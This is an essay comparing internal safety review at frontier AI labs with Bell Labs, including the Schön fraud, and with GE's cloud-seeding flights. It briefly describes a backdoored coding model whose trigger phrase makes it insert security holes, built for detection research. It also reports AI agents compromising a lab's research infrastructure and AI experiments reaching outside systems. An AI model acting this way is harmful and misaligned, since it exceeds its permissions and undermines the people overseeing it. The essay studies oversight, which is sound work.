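# Researcher Autonomy and Internal Safety Review in Frontier AI Labs: Lessons from Industrial Laboratories and Biosafety Committees

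## Researcher autonomy and internal safety review

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their research scientists come from universities and expect considerable control over what they study. Most of their work could not hurt anyone, but a researcher may also want to train a model to deceive people, test how well a model breaks into computers, or write up a weakness that affects the company's customers. Someone then has to review the work and have some power to stop it, preferably without delaying other research. Companies and universities faced versions of this problem in physics, chemistry and genetics long before they faced it in AI.

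### Strategic and operational autonomy

After interviewing staff at corporate laboratories in the United States and Britain, Bailyn (1984) distinguished two kinds of autonomy in *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab*. A scientist can have a lot of one and little of the other. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose which problems to work on, and operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to work on a problem once someone has set it.

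OpenAI claims to offer strategic autonomy. In *Joining OpenAI at 10* (December 2025), Fidji Simo, the executive who runs its product business, wrote that many of the field's breakthroughs, including the GPT series, began as passion projects of one or two researchers. She said the company therefore continues to "give researchers room to follow their interests", and that small groups form around an idea once early results look promising.

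Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* is a good example of operational autonomy. It describes a company that works on "just a few large-scale research efforts". One of these is interpretability, the attempt to work out how the calculations inside a trained model produce its answers. The company has already picked the problem, but every member of the team designs experiments, runs them and interprets the results.

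Neither freedom is worth much without computing power. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said those who did not work on language models were often refused. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after seven years. People close to him said the leadership had rejected appeals for more computing power and staff for work on models that keep learning from new data. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can run hundreds of small self-chosen projects and still turn down the expensive ones. Either way, many projects at OpenAI already need approval on grounds unrelated to safety.

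### Why companies give researchers freedom

Recruitment is the reason for autonomy with the best quantitative evidence. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers received by postdoctoral biologists who each held several at once. Firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less on average. The result depends on comparing offers made to the same person, presumably because the ablest scientists attract offers with both more money and more freedom. Freedom to publish is only one part of autonomy, and a figure for biologists two decades ago can't be applied directly to AI. Still, the finding suggests that a lab that blocks papers will have to pay higher wages or lose people to other employers.

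Companies also expect people to work harder on questions they chose themselves, and the person closest to a problem usually knows better than a manager which experiment is worth running. This local knowledge makes safety review awkward, because the researcher who understands an experiment best is the most likely to notice that it is dangerous but also loses the most by reporting it.

### What counts as a safety review

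Internal safety review is a check by people inside the organisation who have the power to change, delay or stop work that could cause harm. This definition excludes government inspectors and advisers whom the researcher can ignore.

Companies also review research for reasons other than safety, often using the same form and requiring the same signature. In legal review, lawyers ask whether the work could bring a lawsuit or lose the company a patent. In reputational review, reviewers ask how the work would look in the press. In commercial review, they ask whether the project deserves its budget and what competitors would learn from the paper. The refusals that Tworek met were commercial, mixed with a scientific disagreement. The Irish Times reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the company's existing approach was more promising, and nobody in that account called the research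 dangerous.

These reviews all look alike to the researcher, because in each case someone in management is holding up the paper. Their results also overlap. A lawyer who stops a reckless experiment for fear of a lawsuit also protects the public, though that was not the aim. An executive who delays a paper about a product's harm to its users may call the delay a safety measure. One way to tell the reviews apart is to ask what would have to change for the paper to be approved. If it could be published as soon as the company had filed its patent, the review was legal, regardless of what the company called it.

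Research ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, assess studies on human participants. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto power in AI governance, they consider only risks to those participants. They have no authority over harm to third parties or over what others later do with the findings. Such a board would therefore have nothing to examine in a software experiment without human participants, even if the software were dangerous.

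### Before the start, during the work, before publication

Reviewers can intervene before an experiment starts, when the work grows or leaves the laboratory, and before the researcher publishes the results. What they know and what they can still change differ a lot between these stages.

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab wants to know whether the lab's safety tests can find a "backdoor", a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the model's input. She plans to train a small model that writes ordinary code until it encounters a certain phrase, then inserts a security hole. Colleagues who do not know the phrase will try to find the backdoor. Researchers do build models like this, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends such "model organisms", comparing them to the mice with induced diseases on which medical researchers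 test treatments.

Before the researcher starts, the reviewer has only a two-page plan to judge, and nobody knows yet how hard the backdoor will be to detect. But the plan is still easy to change. The reviewer can ask the researcher to keep the model small, run it on machines with no outside connection, and use security holes that any standard scanner would catch. If the reviewer rejects the plan, the researcher loses no completed work.

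Three months later the small model works. She wants to repeat the experiment on the company's most capable model, and another team asks for a copy to try out a code-checking tool on the company's real software. The original plan mentioned neither. The second request is for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that the most advanced systems will run inside companies first, possibly with different safeguards and permissions from the public versions, and recommended a dedicated team and a board to oversee such use. With the backdoored model, a planted fault that was harmless on an isolated machine could now end up in working code, and a reviewer who approved the original plan and never looked again would miss this.

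In the summer of 2026, OpenAI intervened on a far larger scale in work already under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions under the company's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards each capability requires. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers had apparently found other uses for most of the computing. That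 is mildly good news about how much research is lost when work is stopped midway, although the figures do not distinguish researchers' first-choice experiments from their second choices.

Once the experiment is over and the researcher writes her paper, the main concern is what a reader could do with it. A reviewer might ask her to leave out the instructions for hiding the backdoor but keep the results on detecting it, or to warn other labs before the paper appears. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a set of recommendations on responsible publication from a non-profit coalition, pointed to biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields that already routinely handle potentially harmful information. Reviewers have the most information at this stage because the results are in, but it is also the last stage. The model already exists, a dozen colleagues know how it works, and the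 researcher would lose most of a year's work if the reviewer refused publication.

By 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had built all three moments into the rules for its own laboratories. These rules cover "dual-use research of concern", roughly meaning legitimate biology that somebody could misuse to do serious harm. Under the procedure in *Dual-Use Research*, a scientist whose project does not meet the criteria may carry on, but must keep reassessing it and file an annual report. If the project might meet them, the scientist and the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews genetic engineering experiments, must draw up a plan for managing the risk, and the committee then oversees the work. Before sending any manuscript to a journal, the scientist submits it for clearance. The NIH's description of its *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) Committee* suggests that starting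 early is practical because members who hear of a problem at the concept stage can help to fix it "well before publication review".

Reviewers can sort work by risk instead of reading everything, an approach called tiered review. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, wanted scientists to keep misuse in mind throughout a project, starting with its design. But it intended its assessment tools only for the small share of research that raised concern, not for every abstract, poster and manuscript.

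### Stopping harmless work and passing harmful work

Reviewers sometimes mistakenly stop harmless work and sometimes mistakenly approve work that does harm. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modelled the same two errors for firms choosing between good and bad projects, and their algebra applies easily to safety review.

Let p₁ be the chance that a single reviewer approves a harmless project, and p₂ the chance that the reviewer approves a harmful one. Reviewers have some skill, so p₁ is larger than p₂. Suppose two reviewers read every proposal. If both must approve, a harmless project passes with probability p₁² and a harmful one with probability p₂². If one approval is enough, these probabilities rise to p₁(2 − p₁) and p₂(2 − p₂).

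A hypothetical lab receives 1,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are harmful. Each reviewer approves 90% of the harmless proposals and mistakenly approves 20% of the harmful ones.

| Rule | Readings needed | Harmless projects stopped | Harmful projects passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 98 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 2,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 2,000 | 186 | 1 |
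| Three reviewers, majority decides | 3,000 | 27 | 2 |

The two rules for a pair of reviewers take the same effort. Moving from the lenient rule to the strict one catches about six more harmful projects and stops about 176 more harmless ones. The reviewers are no better at telling the projects apart, so the lab can only choose which kind of error to reduce at the expense of the other. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, showed that when a committee of any fixed size requires more votes for approval, it approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. Reducing both errors requires more review. Three reviewers voting by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but they do three times as much reading in total. With enough reviewers in the right arrangement, both error rates could fall almost to zero, but in the model the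 cost of review prevents this.

Which rule is better depends on the stakes. In this example, the strict rule is worth having if one harmful project does more than about 28 times as much damage as one harmless project does good (176 divided by 6, before rounding). An experiment that might release a dangerous virus easily exceeds that ratio, while a study of rude chatbots probably doesn't. So a single rule for all of a lab's research will be too strict for some projects or too loose for others, and quite possibly both.

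The arithmetic overstates how well real reviewers perform because it treats their mistakes as independent. Two colleagues with the same training and the same boss will tend to miss the same things. It also treats the set of proposals as fixed, but Sah and Stiglitz noted that the mix of projects depends partly on what people expect to get approved. A researcher who expects a six-week wait may drop the idea or split it into pieces too small to need review, and neither response would appear in a count of refusals.

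The number of experiments to review is also growing. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each experiment gets less of their attention.

### Questions to ask of any review

Two companies can both have a "review committee" on paper and run entirely different systems. Most of the differences show up in the answers to five questions.

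- What triggers a review? It could be a fixed list of experiments, a request for computing power, a finished manuscript, or the researcher's own sense that something is risky. That last trigger fails precisely when the researcher has not seen the danger.
- Who decides? It matters what the reviewers know about the subject, and also whether they report to someone who wants the project finished.
- How fast? A deadline helps only if everyone knows what happens when it passes. Silence can count as permission or as refusal, and these make for very different systems.
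- What appeal is there? Researchers want somewhere to take a refusal. A colleague who thinks the committee has approved something dangerous needs somewhere to go as well, and companies may find it easier to forget that one.
- Who outside can see? If regulators, journals or the public never learn what a company stopped and why, they have no means of telling a safety decision from a commercial one.

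## Bell Labs: freedom to choose problems, and what review missed

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research and development arm of AT&T, which held a regulated monopoly on telephone service in the United States until 1984. Its staff invented the transistor and the Unix operating system, and its scientists have won 11 Nobel Prizes. Managers gave some researchers remarkable freedom to choose problems, and people who think companies should leave researchers alone tend to cite Bell Labs as proof. But managers kept control of money, patents and the release of papers. Former staff say the control over papers had weakened by 2000. The physicist Hendrik Schön got a long series of fraudulent papers past it.

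### Research without a schedule

Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951, explained the Bell Labs system to the Royal Society in London in 1950. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by a man who had worked for him, quotes his views at length. Kelly classed both research and fundamental development, the first attempt to turn a discovery into something usable, as "non-scheduled" work. Pierce explained that nobody could predict whether a really new device would work. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff, studied both the research and the telephone network and decided which new systems were worth developing. Development engineers then built those systems on a tight schedule, from a laboratory model through a field trial to the final design for the factory.

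Most people at Bell Labs had an ordinary boss and an assigned project. Gilliam, in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, put basic researchers, who had more freedom to choose their problems, at between 7% and 18% of the staff, depending on the year and on who was counting. The labs employed about 15,000 people in the late 1960s, according to Gertner (2026) in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, so roughly 1,000 to 2,700 of them were basic researchers.

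Kelly wanted the researchers to have the same freedoms as university scientists. Professional managers handled budgets, workshops and typing for them. Kelly also kept the researchers out of development work. *Rebel Labs* (2024), an essay that draws on the 1950 lecture, quotes his concern that they might "lose contact with the forefront" of their field. The essay adds that they could still advise the development teams. After the transistor was invented in 1947, Bell Labs immediately set up a separate group to make it usable, and the scientists went on with their research.

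### How researchers found their problems

John Pierce, who later wrote the memoir, joined in 1936. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then more or less left him alone. In an interview that Gilliam quotes, he called this close to "cruel and unusual punishment". He worked out what was useful by talking to people, then moved on to tubes for amplifiers and, as the war approached, for radar. He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

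Gilliam describes the arrangement as a long leash and a narrow fence. Researchers could explore for a while before settling on a project, but they knew it should have some bearing on the telephone business. They could not refuse a colleague who asked for help, and these requests often gave them ideas for new research. The systems engineers also brought them problems from the network, many of them dull. One former executive liked to point out that a plastic cable sheath the labs' chemists developed had saved more money than the whole research budget for the decade in which they worked on it.

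Even the transistor began with an assignment, according to *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010). In 1946, William Shockley asked John Bardeen to find out why the group's attempts at a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. Managers encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study those electrons as basic research, and more than a year later a chance discovery led them to the transistor. Shockley had set the original question, but nobody told the two men how to answer it or gave them a deadline.

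A few people had much more freedom than this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, juggled and rode a unicycle around the building after he became famous. When he left for a university in 1956, he told his supervisor that the freedom he had at Bell Labs had always seemed "something of a special favor".

### What the company controlled

Researchers did not set the budget. Kelly twice offered his resignation to the president of AT&T because he thought important work was underfunded, and he got the money both times.

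Patents affected when researchers could publish. Brinkman (2003), a former vice-president of research at the labs, explained in *Integrity in Industrial Research* that the patent system let scientists publish research without the company losing its rights, while detailed designs and manufacturing processes stayed secret. While they waited for Bell Labs to patent the transistor, Bardeen and Brattain worried that physicists at Purdue University would beat them to it. AT&T probably had less to lose from publication than most companies because, as Gertner notes, it had to share its patents or license them for a modest fee in return for its monopoly.

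Papers also had to pass review by colleagues. Margaritondo (2003), in *Strict Internal Review May Curb Research Fraud*, recalled publishing more than 20 journal articles while he worked at Bell Labs between 1975 and 1977. He called the internal review "an unmitigated nightmare", much tougher than the journals' refereeing. Yet he also described those years as the happiest of his career, and said he felt less pressure there than later as an assistant professor. At least one researcher, then, could tolerate severe review of his results when he had a lot of freedom in producing them.

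Bell Labs thus did little checking before an experiment and a lot before publication. That approach works when the worst likely outcome is a wrong paper, but not when the experiment itself is dangerous.

### Does freedom produce better research?

Bell Labs' record alone can't show whether freedom to choose problems helped its researchers, because there was no otherwise similar lab with stricter managers to compare it with. Organisational researchers have tried to find out by comparing scientists and projects.

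In 1966 Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews published *Scientists in Organizations*, a survey of about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 American laboratories. They compared questionnaire answers with colleagues' ratings and with counts of papers and patents. The better performers generally had a strong say in their own goals, but scientists with doctorates did less well when they set those goals almost entirely alone. Managers tend to give more freedom to people who already do good work, so the survey can't establish whether the freedom or the good work came first.

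Bailyn, whose distinction between strategic and operational autonomy runs through this whole subject, asked 18 professionals at a consumer products company to rate their own freedom on scales running up to nine. She had performance ratings for ten of them. The averages were as follows:

| Group | Choice of problems, at first | Choice of problems, now | Choice of methods, at first | Choice of methods, now |
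| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five top performers | 3.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Five average performers | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The top performers remembered starting with much less choice of problems than the others and ended up with more. Perhaps early direction helped them, or perhaps they earned their freedom by doing well. Ten people's recollections can't show which explanation is right, and Bailyn called the data "suggestive at best". The laboratories she visited also did little long-range basic research, so they resembled the development side of Bell Labs more than Kelly's unscheduled side.

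Her interviews are more useful for thinking about review. Only two of the 16 professionals she interviewed in depth at one laboratory wanted the academic kind of freedom, and only three of 14 at another. People were annoyed instead by having to collect signatures for how they carried out their work. One said that approval processes "destroy initiative". Safety reviewers mostly intervene in how research is done, by asking for a smaller model or an isolated machine rather than a different topic. So a request that a reviewer considers mild may interfere with the freedom that industrial researchers care about most. Researchers who have come to an AI lab straight from a university may feel differently.

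*Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs*, a field study, compared 32 scientists who worked on one-person projects under high or low autonomy. Development scientists with more autonomy found their work more gratifying and got on better with colleagues. Research scientists, who supposedly value freedom more, showed no such difference, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed one.

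Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020), in *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, studied when companies let researchers make decisions on individual projects. They argued that the two usual motives for granting autonomy, using researchers' local knowledge and encouraging extra effort, should respond in opposite ways to "project-relevant capital", meaning resources that make researchers more productive on a particular project. Computing power would be an obvious example at a frontier AI lab. They found that autonomy was higher on projects with little or a lot of this capital than on those in between, which they treat as suggestive evidence that both motives are at work. Because the finding is about when companies grant autonomy, it can't by itself show that autonomy made projects turn out better.

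### Monopoly money and success stories

Kelly's management of Bell Labs was not especially light. Pierce remembered that Kelly expected obedience once he had given an order, including on the direction of technical programmes. The common view that Bell Labs proves the case for light management has two other problems.

One problem is that few companies have the money to wait 30 years for a product, as Bell Labs did with the cellular phone. Riordan wrote that a few pennies of every dollar Americans spent on toll calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and AT&T's manufacturing arm. By the early 1980s the labs' budget was $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The labs' engineers first sketched a cellular phone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

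William Baker, president of Bell Labs, told a Senate antitrust subcommittee in 1974 that the idea of the labs surviving outside the Bell System would be "laughable were it not so sinister", as *Physics Today* reported. He had an interest in saying so, but he was at least partly right. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, managers tried to keep basic research going but found it increasingly hard to justify work that would not pay off within several years. At the end of the 1990s, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* argued that the labs had recovered and that scores of scientists still did basic research there, though with more emphasis on business goals. Either way, researchers had less freedom once the labs lost their guaranteed income. Frontier AI labs have enormous budgets but compete directly with one another, so their position is closer to AT&T's after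 the breakup than before it.

The other problem is that people study Bell Labs because it succeeded, often through accounts by its admirers. Members of its own technical staff wrote the volumes of Bell Labs' *A History of Engineering & Science in the Bell System* (1984) about work in which they were active. Physics Today (1991) called a later book by Jeremy Bernstein "admittedly an idealized portrait". Gertner's much shorter account does mention failures, such as the expensive and clumsy Picture Phone, and managers who saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. But a list of famous inventions and famous misses leaves out the freely chosen projects that failed unnoticed. It also leaves out the many companies that set up central laboratories on the Bell Labs model in the 1950s and 1960s. Riordan describes how these laboratories declined too.

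Bell Labs shows that a company can give a minority of its scientists a lot of freedom to choose their problems and still get work it can use. It is unclear how much that freedom contributed compared with the money, the hiring and the systems engineers. As early as 1975, Pierce thought research would easily drift away from the organisation's purpose under weaker leaders than Kelly.

### The Schön fraud

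Hendrik Schön arrived at Bell Labs as an intern in 1997, when the labs belonged to Lucent Technologies, a company spun off from AT&T. Between 1998 and 2002 he and his co-authors reported that they had made organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. He wrote some 100 papers in a few years, according to MIT News. Other groups could not reproduce the results. In the spring of 2002 physicists inside and outside the company showed managers that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike.

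Bell Labs then asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to lead an investigation. His five-person committee was mostly external, but one member worked at Bell Labs and another at a Lucent spin-off. Beasley said such members helped the others understand the institution, as reported in Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct*.

In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), Beasley, Datta and colleagues examined 24 allegations about the work of Schön, a Bell Labs physicist, and found misconduct in 16. Two of the others had no clear connection to a publication. The remaining six troubled the committee, but the evidence was not compelling. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives an example from a paper on superconductivity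 in a plastic. Two curves supposedly from different measurements matched at all but one point when one was multiplied by 3.96. In another paper, Schön had replaced data with a mathematical function because, he told the committee, a smoother curve "would look much better". He insisted that he had really observed the effects, but Bell Labs fired him.

The committee cleared all 20 co-authors of misconduct. It also asked whether they had taken enough responsibility for their papers, and concluded that they mostly had. It left one case open because scientists had no agreed standard to judge it by. Physics Today reported that this part of the inquiry focused on Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, and on whether he should have demanded more proof of the extraordinary results. Management had asked the committee about misconduct, data and method, and the committee's summary contains no finding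 on the managers.

### Why the papers got out

Former staff blamed the decline of internal review. John Rowell, once a director at the labs, told Physics Today that some of the old processes seemed to have been "forgotten or abandoned". Margaritondo believed that the review of his day would have stopped a single grossly fraudulent paper, and that a run of flashy results would have brought merciless scrutiny. His claim is plausible for some of the material. A strict reader could have objected to results that contradicted known physics, or to a preprint whose precision would have required about 5,000 measurements. But almost anyone who reads only the manuscript will miss invented data that looks reasonable, and a reviewer can spot a copied curve only by comparing the two papers.

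Only Schön had seen the important experiments. Others supplied materials, but he made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and a crucial machine was in his old laboratory in Konstanz, Germany. He had deleted almost all the raw data and kept no proper records, and no working devices remained. The co-authors, the journals and the company's patent applications therefore all depended on graphs he had produced. The company later withdrew six of those applications in the United States.

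This is an extreme case of reviewers making the same mistake together. If each of the 20 co-authors had had an independent 10% chance of spotting the fraud, the chance that at least one would spot it would have been 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. None of them did, presumably because they were all looking at the same finished graphs. Sending one person to Konstanz would have helped much more than adding another reader.

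Managers did have doubts. *May 28, 2002* (2012), a blog post by a committee member, describes internal records of serious concern going back at least to the summer of 2001. Managers urged Schön to help others reproduce his insulating films and told him that strengthening existing work mattered more than new breakthroughs. Yet that autumn they praised his molecular transistor in a press release. One manager reportedly told an internal meeting that it was fine if the work was not completely correct, because it was exciting enough to stimulate further research. The committee member thought the managers had deceived themselves, and did not believe that any of them knew the results were faked.

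Brinkman, who ran research until autumn 2001, denied that corporate pressure had anything to do with the Schön case. Schön had done most of the work in Germany while waiting for a visa. But Brinkman conceded that managers were paying more attention to applied research and could be accused of neglect "in that sense". Elsewhere he said that most specialists had suspected error and did not think of fraud until people outside the field pointed to examples.

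Schön's case was a failure of integrity, so it is only partly comparable to a safety failure. A researcher who plans a dangerous experiment usually isn't hiding anything. She may describe it honestly but miss the danger, and then a careful reader of her plan can catch far more than a careful reader of Schön's papers could. Safety failures can also be harder to reverse, since nobody can recall an escaped virus the way a journal can retract a false paper.

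Still, a safety reviewer who reads only what the researcher writes has the same weakness as Schön's reviewers. If a plan promises that a model will run on an isolated machine, someone other than the plan's author should be able to inspect the machine and its logs. Doubts should also lead to action. Bell Labs' managers gave Schön sensible advice in 2001, but they did not make the next announcement wait until a colleague had repeated the experiment. A safety team that can only offer advice when it suspects a problem will be in much the same position.

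After the scandal, Bell Labs required its scientists to post every manuscript on an internal server for technical comments. This gave people outside a paper's speciality a chance to spot what the specialists had overlooked. Researchers also had to archive their computer files and mark changes with visible strikeouts, so that a later investigator would have records to inspect. Neither rule limited which problems researchers could choose.

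## General Electric: cloud seeding and the company's lawyers, 1946 to 1952

In 1946, scientists at the General Electric (GE) Research Laboratory in Schenectady, New York, had learned to turn clouds into ice crystals and were planning to try it outdoors. Unlike a fraudulent paper from Bell Labs, which could waste other physicists' time, these experiments might endanger the public, because no one knew whether they could bury a town in snow. GE's managers consulted the company's chief lawyer, stopped the flights, and let them resume once the US military had agreed to do the flying. The fullest record is Havens's *History of Project Cirrus*, which GE itself issued in 1952.

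### From smoke screens to snow

Irving Langmuir, who led the work, was the first industrial scientist to win a Nobel Prize. GE let him choose his own projects, and according to Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand*, he liked to enter new fields with a few assistants and work from his own ideas. His wartime research led him to study clouds. His assistant Vincent Schaefer recalled in *The Serendipitous Happenings Which Led to Weather Modification* (1981) that they began with smoke filters in 1940, then designed a generator that hid ships and troops behind oil fog. Later they went up Mount Washington in New Hampshire to study radio static in snow, and from 1944 they studied the ice that forms on aircraft wings. The clouds on the summit were full of supercooled water, which stays liquid below its normal freezing point.

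Military money ended with the war, and Schaefer spent much of 1946 looking for a way to make supercooled clouds freeze. He breathed into a GE freezer to make a small cloud and sprinkled different substances into it. On 13 July the freezer could not get cold enough in the heat, so he added a block of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide), and the cloud immediately filled with ice crystals. In November his colleague Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide, whose crystals resemble ice, had a similar effect. Experimenters could also burn it and release the smoke from the ground, without using a plane.

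GE did have a safety officer. In *The Lighter Side of Life with Project Cirrus* (1981), Duncan Blanchard, who joined the group in 1948, repeated a story told by Bernard's brother, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. In the story, the officer nearly fainted at the state of Bernard's laboratory, where a clumsy visitor could apparently have died in a thousand ways, and the officer told Bernard off. That sort of inspection protects people inside the laboratory, but the cloud experiments were about to move outdoors.

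On 13 November 1946 Schaefer flew in a small rented plane to a cloud about four miles long over western Massachusetts. He dropped about three pounds of crushed dry ice before the dispenser froze, then tipped the rest out of the window. Langmuir watched from the airport at Schenectady as long curtains of snow appeared below the cloud. GE issued a press release the next day. Langmuir said the method could "generate hundreds of millions of tons of snow over a large area".

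Schaefer made three more successful flights. After the one on 20 December, heavy snow fell around Schenectady. Time's *Science*, part of a 1950 cover story on Langmuir, described snarled traffic, accidents and a drop in business for department stores. Although nobody could easily show that the dry ice had caused any of this, GE had just told the newspapers that it could make snow, and its wealth made it an attractive target for lawsuits.

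### What the company did

Havens recorded that Chauncey Suits, the director of research, took the matter to GE's general counsel, and that the company stopped all seeding flights until the government sponsored them. In February 1947 GE won a contract from the Army Signal Corps and the Office of Naval Research, and the Air Force provided aircraft and crews. The joint programme soon became Project Cirrus. The contract left all the flying to government staff, and GE told its scientists to keep to laboratory work and reports.

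Invention & Technology dates the halt to November 1946, but Havens put it after the December snowfall, and Schaefer's three extra flights fit the later date better. If Havens was right, the managers let the flights continue for more than a month after announcing the discovery, and acted only after a storm frightened them.

This was plainly a legal review, because the flights could resume as soon as someone else was responsible for them. According to Invention & Technology, GE wanted government funding for the legal immunity that came with it. Suits cheerfully told Time that GE had "disassociated itself legally from rainmaking in the fanciest ways it can think of". The measures that Havens listed settled who would fly and who would be responsible for the results. None of them limited how much dry ice a plane could drop or ruled out any kind of weather as too dangerous to seed.

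The arrangement worked very well for keeping research going. The scientists lost some operational autonomy because they no longer ran their own flights, but they kept their subject and gained the use of a fleet of military aircraft. The separation was looser in practice than on paper. Blanchard recalled that laboratory staff often went along on the seeding missions.

### The hurricane of October 1947

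Within eight months of the contract, Project Cirrus had moved from seeding snow clouds to seeding a hurricane. Commander Daniel Rex was the project's field director, and the operation used Air Force planes, Navy personnel and scientific advice from GE. Marquardt (2016) wrote in *Benchmarks* that the scientists hoped to weaken the storm, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wrote in *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment* that the crew dropped the dry ice "just to see what would happen".

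The planners took one precaution for the public by waiting for a storm that seemed to have left land for good. It had crossed Florida on 12 October, and by the next afternoon it was about 415 miles east of Jacksonville and heading out to sea. One B-17 bomber seeded the clouds, a second followed to photograph them, and Schaefer watched from a third aircraft. The crews stayed out of the eye and the heaviest rain because their navigation equipment was poor, so they seeded only the outer clouds. They dropped 180 pounds of dry ice: 80 pounds along a track of more than 100 miles, then two loads of 50 pounds each into the top of one large cloud.

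The cloud layer beneath the planes began to break up after the first run, and the large cloud kept growing after it received the two heavier loads. Schaefer saw a long trough in the seeded clouds but doubted that the dry ice could have much effect on the storm's progress. According to NOAA, he was also directing the other two planes, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to limit himself to laboratory work and reports.

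When the planes went back the next day, the crews had trouble finding the hurricane. It had turned sharply left, was nearly 100 miles west of where they expected it, and was strengthening. It struck near Savannah, Georgia. Hagen and Landsea (2013), in *Best Track Committee Re-Analysis Comments for 1947*, put landfall at 11:00 UTC on 15 October, early morning local time, with winds of 90 knots (about 104 miles an hour). One person died in the storm surge, and damage in Georgia and South Carolina came to $2 million.

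People in Savannah were furious and threatened to sue. Project Cirrus cancelled a planned press conference, according to the Science History Institute's *Manufacturing Weather*. Langmuir then made the lawyers' job harder by announcing that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. A month after the flight, he told the National Academy of Sciences that, with more knowledge, people should be able to "abolish the evil effects of these hurricanes".

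He was almost certainly wrong about the turn. Marquardt reports that later investigators found the storm had begun to turn west before the seeding, and the Science History Institute attributes its path to natural steering currents. Earlier hurricanes had followed similar tracks without being seeded. Hugh Willoughby, an atmospheric scientist who studied later seeding attempts, told Marquardt that the landfall was "almost certainly not because of seeding".

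Marquardt also cited a comparison between the heat a hurricane releases each day and the energy of 400 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons each, beside which 180 pounds of dry ice seems negligible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the dry ice was meant to set off freezing in supercooled water, not to overpower the storm. Freezing water releases heat, so a small trigger might in principle have had a large effect. Scientists had a better objection only in the 1980s, when measurements showed that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for this to work.

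Havens's history contradicts Marquardt's claim that GE withdrew its support for fear of lawsuits. Blanchard's career does too, since he joined the GE group a few months after the hurricane. GE's later publicity has been more selective. Kellner's *Cool Science* (2020), an article on the company's website, describes the hurricane flight in detail, including its altitude, but omits the hurricane's landfall.

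### Was the public any safer?

GE's shareholders were better protected after February 1947, but it is much harder to argue the same for people living under the clouds. The company had stopped its flights, which ended the risk from them, and the contract started them again with bigger aircraft and more money. Schaefer counted 272 field experiments over the life of the project. The transfer also made possible the most alarming experiment of the series, on a hurricane 415 miles offshore that a small company plane could hardly have reached.

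Handing the work to the government had some advantages. Military crews were presumably better at flying in bad weather. Much of the work later moved to New Mexico, where, according to Time, clouds often come singly and people were glad of rain. A government can also weigh possible public benefits against possible harms, while a company lawyer mostly considers the harms. But someone in the government has to do that weighing, and the planning for the hurricane suggests that nobody did much of it. "No one had thought through what would happen if you seeded a hurricane," Willoughby said. The scientists who had the idea had returned to an advisory role, and the people flying the planes could assume that a Nobel laureate's laboratory knew what dry ice would do.

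The harmless outcome doesn't do much to excuse the planners. In 1947 they knew less about the inside of a hurricane than Willoughby did, and the man who inspired the project believed that seeding could move one. Anyone who believed that should have wanted a rule about where the storm might go. The residents of Savannah had not agreed to take part, and neither had the owners of the outside systems that AI experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic reached in 2026.

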